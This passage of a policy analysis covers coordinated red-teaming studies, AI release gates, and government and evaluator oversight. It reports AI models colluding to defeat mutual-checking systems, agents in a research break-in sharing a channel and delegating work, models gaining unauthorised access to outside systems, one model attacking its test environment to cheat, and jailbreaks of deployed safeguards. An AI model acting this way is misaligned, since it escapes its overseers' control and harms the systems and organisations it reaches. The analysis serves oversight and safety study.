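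|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence that adding attackers doesn't automatically make a red team stronger, but much weaker evidence that coordination is useless. Two of the models almost always leaked to a single attacker, so four attackers could hardly have succeeded more often. Another two almost never leaked to anyone. Only GPT-OSS left much room for a difference in either direction.

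The way the researchers counted tokens also put the group at a disadvantage. They counted the conversation history each time an attacker read it, the private discussion, and the tokens used by an extra agent that chose who would speak next. So the four attackers probably made fewer requests to the target than one attacker could with the same budget. The four also all followed the same strategy and could not invent emergencies, which real attackers might do.

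*SwarmLeak* also gave the group little opportunity to achieve more together than one member could alone. The target decided by itself whether to post a patient's name, so one persuasive message was enough. Farajidizaji and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research case study of an attack that depends on having more than one identity. The attacker controlled three identities, which backed up one another's false claims until an agent disclosed private information.

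*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Its team of specialised agents solved 25 hacking puzzles more reliably and efficiently than single agents with the same tools. In a separate test of deception, the team also extracted more information with less risk of detection. But the same tools don't guarantee the same amount of work, and the paper didn't compare the team with several agents working separately. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from having more agents.

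*MAStrike* (2026) comes closer to comparing equal numbers. It studied systems in which several AI agents check one another's work, and let attackers control two of them. When the two colluded, attacks succeeded 51% to 62% of the time on average, depending on the model behind the system. Earlier methods, also limited to two agents, almost always failed in most settings. The difference is partly due to *MAStrike*'s more careful choice of which two agents to control. Still, collusion ought to help when a system's safety depends on its agents catching one another's mistakes.

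*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) is the study that best separates sharing information from acting together. It simulated an organisation's email. In one version, attackers pooled the old emails from several stolen accounts, but only one account sent the fraudulent message. In a second version, the other stolen accounts sent messages supporting it. Both versions evaded detection better than an attack from a single account, and the supporting messages helped far more than the pooled emails. Adding more accounts helped less and less, so a red team might learn most of what it needs from a fairly small group.

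Together, these experiments suggest that coordination adds most when accounts can vouch for one another or bypass a check that depends on several agents, and little when one good message is enough. This supports focusing group tests on joint effects, such as collusion over ratings or a shared memory.

Simulated agents may still be poor substitutes for a human crowd. All the attackers in *SwarmLeak* used the same model, GLM 5.2, partly because some other models often refused to attack. Members of a real forum have different skills, get bored, and show off to one another. A company could check its simulation by running a small exercise with people, once with a shared channel and once without, and comparing the results with the simulation's.

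This problem is smaller when the expected attackers are AI agents. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a shared communication channel, exchanged information and delegated work to one another, according to the company's investigation, which Farajidizaji and colleagues summarise. A red team of agents would imitate that kind of attack fairly directly.

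## Whether release stages ever stop a launch

Red-teaming and small trials protect the public only if a bad result can delay a launch. For years there was little evidence that it could. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a developer to withhold its model. OpenAI also published the largest GPT-2 even though its detector fell short of the company's own standard.

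A release stage can stop a launch only if the developer holds back a model that does badly, instead of starting the next stage on roughly the planned date anyway. A model that passes every test moves on either way, so the difference shows only when a model does badly. OpenAI reported several such cases in 2026.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out its current practice, which divides the life of its most capable models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

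| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI does first | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Cuts the environment off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
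| External deployment | The public | Runs more safety tests and automated attacks, publishes the results and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers | The model's own training, filters and later investigation of accounts |

Isolation matters most during research because a model hasn't finished its safety training, and OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on the model's training to prevent harm. The model may also be working in a very large group (OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem) and taking far more actions than people could check. OpenAI constantly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. Staff can cut off the output of any research job within 35 seconds, even if the researcher forgot to program a way to stop it.

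Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. For Astra, which it released in September, OpenAI introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before wider use by staff, to test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The testing includes replaying staff's past coding sessions, similar to the replay of ChatGPT conversations.

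OpenAI describes what it tests in much more detail than which results would keep a model at its current release stage, so readers can't tell from the rules alone whether a model must pass the reviews to advance.

### Anthropic, Google and others

Anthropic has moved from withholding a whole model to withholding some of a model's capabilities. In April 2026, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely. On 9 November, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on computer security and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

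This suits most users, who want help with tasks like spreadsheets and don't miss the restricted abilities. It also makes caution easier for Anthropic, which can now restrict a dangerous ability without giving up the launch. But the safeguards have to hold. In April, somebody who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get access through Anthropic or one of its partners, whereas anyone can sign up for Fable 5.2 and start looking for a jailbreak. Participants in the bounty for the earlier Fable 5 found two narrow jailbreaks, so such safeguards are good but not perfect. Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, after it had launched, so no release stage had stopped the launch.

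On 30 September, Google said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and restrict who could use it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding the whole model is closer to what Anthropic did in April than to what Anthropic did in November.

Meta and xAI have published frameworks that describe how they would manage dangerous models, but a company's response when a model fails is better evidence than these promises. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The length of the delay apparently didn't depend on a test result, so it looks more like a planned wait than a condition for release. Published weights can't be recalled, so companies that publish them, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, have the most reason to make release depend on test results.

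### What OpenAI held back

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | From | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its latest models | July | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Summer | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Early August | Public release in early September |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | Work resumed on 1 October |
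| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra the same month |

The two training pauses that began in July and September delayed work inside the company. The other cases show more directly whether a developer will hold back a product.

OpenAI delayed Astra after a test result. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Critical is the top rating in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release. OpenAI may not release a model rated High, the next level down, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model rated Critical needs safeguards of that standard during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

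Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. It also reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so from the start the company was deciding when and on what terms to launch.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It had trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

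Astra's test results were much better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra refused 91.5% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although other filters might have caught some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

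OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public within days, as Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September. This was about four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI first gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its trusted access programme. It warned everyone else that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

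A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch was delayed because everything stopped after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. A gate should produce that second kind of delay, and the public did get a more restricted product later than planned. But the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had kept failing.

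GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers want persistence, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement it could have sold.

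The timing makes OpenAI's motives harder to read. The announcement came the day before its annual developer conference, when a company would normally want a new model to show. It also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when growing pressure on the industry over safety gave a company something to gain from looking careful.

OpenAI described the decision as a delay, but it seems never to have released the model that failed. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a post on GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of that month. If GPT-6.2 was the replacement, users waited only five to nine weeks for it.

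Testimony in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman also described earlier delays. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, said that the committee had twice made a more or less formal request to hold a model back, in a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had delayed a model without a formal request for delay, and that nobody had pushed back.

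This suggests that the public record misses some delays. Outsiders cannot judge the two formal delays without knowing which models were delayed, what was wrong with them and how long each delay lasted. A delay that gave the committee an extra week to read a report would mean much less than one that made the company fix a dangerous fault.

Developers also delay things for reasons unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. There's no evidence that a shortage explains the decision on GPT-6.1 less than three weeks later. But a company loses less by holding back a model when it's already struggling to serve its customers, so a delay then is weaker evidence of what it would do with computing power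 to spare.

### When a pause may end

OpenAI ended each of its pauses when it judged its safeguards to be good enough. In September, it promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported. It added safeguards, including new blocks at two independent points in its network, and the pause lasted eleven days. Because resuming depended on OpenAI's own confidence, an outsider could not have predicted from the promise how long the pause would last.

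Other developers leave the same gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares their policies and lists conditions for halting development among the shared elements. Where the policies give figures, most are for how capable a model must be before the company has to act. The policies hardly ever specify how well safeguards must work before the company may continue, beyond reducing the risk to an "acceptable" level. Protection against theft is a partial exception, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a published five-level security scale.

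A complete rule would pair a measure of the danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such pairs, drawn from risk management in other industries. If the danger measure passes its threshold, the safeguard measure has to reach its own, and the company pauses until it does.

For Astra, OpenAI could have announced in August that it would keep a model with Critical hacking ability inside the company unless the model tried to attack surrounding systems in fewer than one test in a thousand. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent tests without an attempt would have shown this with 95% confidence. OpenAI did run tests of this kind and reported that Astra made no attempts. But it hadn't published a threshold beforehand, so readers couldn't know whether two attempts, or twenty, would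 have changed the decision.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

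Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If one company releases a model with a weak filter, a second can decide that its own equally weak filter adds little to the existing danger, and a third can then cite both to justify its own release. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but together they lower the standard for everyone.

The scores need some care because Stelling and colleagues compared a very young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. They also scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what those companies do. The study predates all the delays OpenAI reported in the summer and autumn of 2026. A more telling figure is 51%, the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on each point, which suggests that companies could do far better using practices others have already adopted.

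When Astra reached Critical, the top rating in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI had not specified the safeguards a Critical model would need. Its reason was that it would update the framework before any model became Critical, but as Not For Private Gain pointed out, it had not updated the document since April 2025. OpenAI therefore had to show that Astra's safeguards met a standard it hadn't written down. It also restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

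In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and breaking it can lead to penalties under California's law. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level. The state would therefore find it harder to enforce that commitment, which is OpenAI's clearest promise to stop.

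There is a reasonable case for leaving developers some discretion. If OpenAI had fixed its release criteria in July, they would probably have focused on hacking and could have missed the combination of persistence and unauthorised behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1. Publishing thresholds also gives developers an incentive to train a model until it passes the test without making it any safer. A company could avoid both problems by treating its published criteria as necessary but not sufficient for release, leaving its researchers free to object to something the tests had missed.

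Safety cases could also help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before releasing a model, the developer might argue that its filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff will catch the rest in time, and give evidence for both claims. This exposes weak points better than a list of test scores. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A safety case written after the company has chosen a launch date could still become a justification for that date, so before running the tests, the developer should write down what would make the argument fail.

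### Harm before any release

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier. The main model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so it would never have reached a launch decision.

OpenAI had opportunities to stop the internal test that led to the break-in. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. When the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later, and the break-in followed. In effect, OpenAI had paused and restarted without finding out what was wrong, which a criterion for restarting should prevent.

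Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems at this stage, after they were accidentally left in environments that weren't isolated.

Stopping internal work ought to be easier than stopping a launch because it doesn't disappoint any customers. But it is still expensive, and a research team with a deadline may be just as reluctant to stop as a sales team. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

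OpenAI's most useful change was to make pausing the default after a likely security breach. In June, staff had needed a reason to stop the test. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

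An early test came on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, this took about two hours longer than the rule allowed. On 9 November, OpenAI announced the system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds.

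## Who should decide when a model moves to the next stage

Each time OpenAI paused and restarted its work in 2026, it judged its own safeguards. A developer is the obvious candidate to do this because its staff know the system best, hold the logs and can switch it off in seconds. They also have the most to lose from a late launch. Outside evaluators have less at stake, but they depend on the developer for access. A government can force a company to wait, though it may understand the model less well than the company. In June 2026, the American government intervened in two companies' launches within three weeks, which provides some evidence of how government intervention works.

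### Three models in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

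The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said, so the public could wait much longer. If a company gave officials a model on 1 March, released it to the partners on 31 March and tested it with them for a month, the public would get it at the end of April. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew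 both models from everyone.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (ABC News, 2026) reported that about 20 customers got access. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent names, officials gave feedback, and the government had approved the first users. If so, officials were choosing who took part in a closed beta.

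| Model | First users outside the company | What the government did | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public, 9 June | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June and lifted the controls on 30 June | 9 to 12 June, and again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, 9 June | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June and approved some American organisations on 26 June | None, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations |
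| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers, 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the preview | 9 July |

### Why the government stepped in

The directive came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Reuters later saw a copy, in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

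The immediate cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

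An anonymous White House official gave another reason, telling Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after spending hours begging Anthropic to cooperate (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company said it had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to it told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for something new on 12 June, but neither side has published what it asked for or refused.

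A group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift the directive. Their open letter had more than 80 signatures at first and later more than 100. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. An executive at another security company told SC Media that attackers ignore the restrictions that bind defenders.

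Many of the signatories worked for companies that benefit from access to strong models, but their main claim is easy to test. Anthropic reported testing it on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. The government has published no contrary evidence. The critics have the better case on the bypass itself.

A weakness of their argument is that comparing a model only with what competitors already sell can lower the standard for everyone, as Stelling and colleagues found in companies' own safety policies. The argument works better here because the question was whether to recall Fable 5, and removing it could not protect anyone from a capability that Kimi 2.7 also had. It would be a poor reason to release a model that made a dangerous task slightly easier.

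Lutnick's fear of foreign intelligence services is a separate concern because it is about who uses the model, not what one bypass reveals. But Fable 5 returned to users worldwide with a better filter, and Anthropic announced no nationality checks. Either the government had stopped worrying about foreign users, or the bypass had mattered more all along.

The legal tool also caused problems. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control exports of emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because foreign customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and export rules don't cover remote access. Restricting access by nationality was a poor match for the danger, since the rule would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass and stopped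 Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on a fix.

### What the delays revealed

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the fault Anthropic fixed during the delay was minor, and it could probably have been fixed with the model still in use.

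The episode showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic afterwards began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a technique on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same thing. If a scale like this had been in place on 12 June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same four scores.

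Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. None of these conditions is a measurable threshold, so Anthropic can't be sure it is meeting them, and other companies can't tell from them what they would need to do.

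Even less is known about what the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview revealed. OpenAI had said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards would stop legitimate users from finishing normal work, and that outside experts would keep attacking the system alongside its automated search for jailbreaks. When the model became generally available on 9 July, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). He didn't list them in that report, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the model safer.

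If the safeguards disrupted normal work at one organisation in ten, a preview with 20 customers had an 88% chance of including at least one that ran into the problem. But vetted partners were unlikely to attack the model, so any evidence about hostile users had to come from the hired experts, who could have done the same work without a preview.

OpenAI said a process like this shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that tests can't capture every way people might combine the model with other tools, and that this uncertainty was partly why it had chosen a phased release. That is a good reason for a limited preview even if no government asks for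 one, but citing it doesn't fit Altman's statement that the company had planned to admit everyone on the first day.

OpenAI's objection is stronger as a complaint about how officials chose the customers. A company that runs its own closed beta can choose to admit a hospital in Brazil, but when a government influences the list, foreign organisations depend on officials who aren't accountable to them. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over American models as a "kill switch".

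### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by its early August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

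Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of a government review process for AI models, based on accounts from sources. The process covers closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own staff's access, keep the model in a highly secure environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

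Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine roughly what the public will get, but they arrive late, when the company has a launch date and changes are expensive. Limiting staff access during the review reduces the risk of an accident or theft, but it could also leave problems undiscovered. OpenAI found its long-running model's worst behavior by letting some employees use it. A company could still gather that kind of evidence by finishing its internal trial before the review.

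The framework excludes open models, which is harder to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall published weights. The reason may be practical, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers have little reason to hand them to the National Security Agency.

Whether the scheme is voluntary is also in dispute. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing unless an existing law or a new one from Congress allowed it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company can feel compelled without a licensing law. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they didn't follow the order's pathway. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created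 a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argued that OpenAI was unlikely to refuse even a polite request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

People other than the administration's opponents make this complaint too. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had predicted that the order would lead to involuntary licensing wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. A company that doesn't know the requirements can't prepare for the review and can only ask the officials what they want.

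Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a security risk, so it is natural to suspect retaliation. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability in general, though they treated OpenAI more gently. Published criteria would let people check whether both companies faced the same standard.

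The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that CAISI, which already evaluates models under agreements with their developers, should judge how dangerous a model is, and that the export control bureau should act only on CAISI's written finding. For an emergency suspension, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send its finding to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

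Separating the evaluator from the enforcer is sensible, and a written finding would have given Anthropic something to contest. The expiry date would not have helped in this case, since the controls lasted only 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm is also too strict. If a model could help someone disable a power grid, the government should be able to act before anyone does. A better test would be based on how likely and severe the harm is, and how much of it a suspension would prevent.

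In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day it withdrew the models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the directive met none of these conditions. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to trigger a recall, practically all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

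### Evaluators with a desk but no veto

Outside evaluators could supply the technical facts if they see enough of the model early enough. Before Fable 5's launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Within three days of the launch, the government knew of Amazon's narrower jailbreak. The testers were looking mainly for something more serious, so they hadn't necessarily failed, but they could not settle in advance what officials would consider acceptable.

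Testing just before launch also misses dangers that arise earlier, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the break-in. METR later embedded staff at both companies. Ten days before the announcement, Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. The announcement named no partner and set no terms of access.

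Anthropic had just hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, for at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm with that much to lose might hesitate to tell its client to cancel a launch. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that it was paying because neither existed yet.

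The terms for independent evaluators became clearer in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

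| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Veto over reports | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | None announced | OpenAI may request one |

Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates its power. An examiner works for a supervisor that can fine a bank or order it to change its practices, while METR's main power is to publish. That power can still be considerable, particularly when customers and investors are paying attention, but it depends on timing. If an assessor finishes a critical report five days before a launch and agrees to wait 30 days before publishing it, the report will come out 25 days after the model does.

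OpenAI may have good reasons to ask for a delay, such as time to fix a fault before criminals learn of it. The assessor could still publish one sentence before the launch, stating whether it agrees that the model is ready, without revealing the fault. A company that overruled its assessor would then have to explain itself while people could still object. Redactions need a similar safeguard. If each report showed how many passages the company had removed and whether any would change the conclusions, readers would know how far to trust it.

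### What the law requires

European and Californian law leaves most release decisions with the developer. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to an official check on a small trial. It covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before they go on sale. The developer must get a national authority to approve its test plan. A test may normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must usually give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem or suspend the test until it does.

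These rules resemble what Miller and colleagues wanted for chatbots that learn. But an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so a company could launch a chatbot like Tay in Europe without submitting such a plan.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025, it has required developers to evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't require developers to get permission before launch. Under Article 93, however, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Commerce used roughly the same power against Fable 5, but the Commission's power was already set out in legislation.

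A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties and lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might start with only vetted users, widen access according to what it learns from monitoring, or initially withhold a model's weights. The Code doesn't specify how many users a stage should include or how long it should last, and signatories can choose other measures.

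California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require the state to approve a release. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and a violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million. A company can comply by following a weak framework, although the public can read it and see that it is weak.

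None of these provisions mentions coordinated attackers. Article 55 doesn't specify how many people an adversarial test should imitate, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method of red-teaming. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have protection against data poisoning where appropriate, but it doesn't distinguish between a single attacker and a group that colludes. The Code offers the best basis for requiring a group test, because it calls for signatories to match the skill and effort that realistic misusers would put into getting dangerous results from a model. People who swap jailbreaks on a forum are realistic misusers, so a signatory that tested only against isolated individuals would have to justify that choice.
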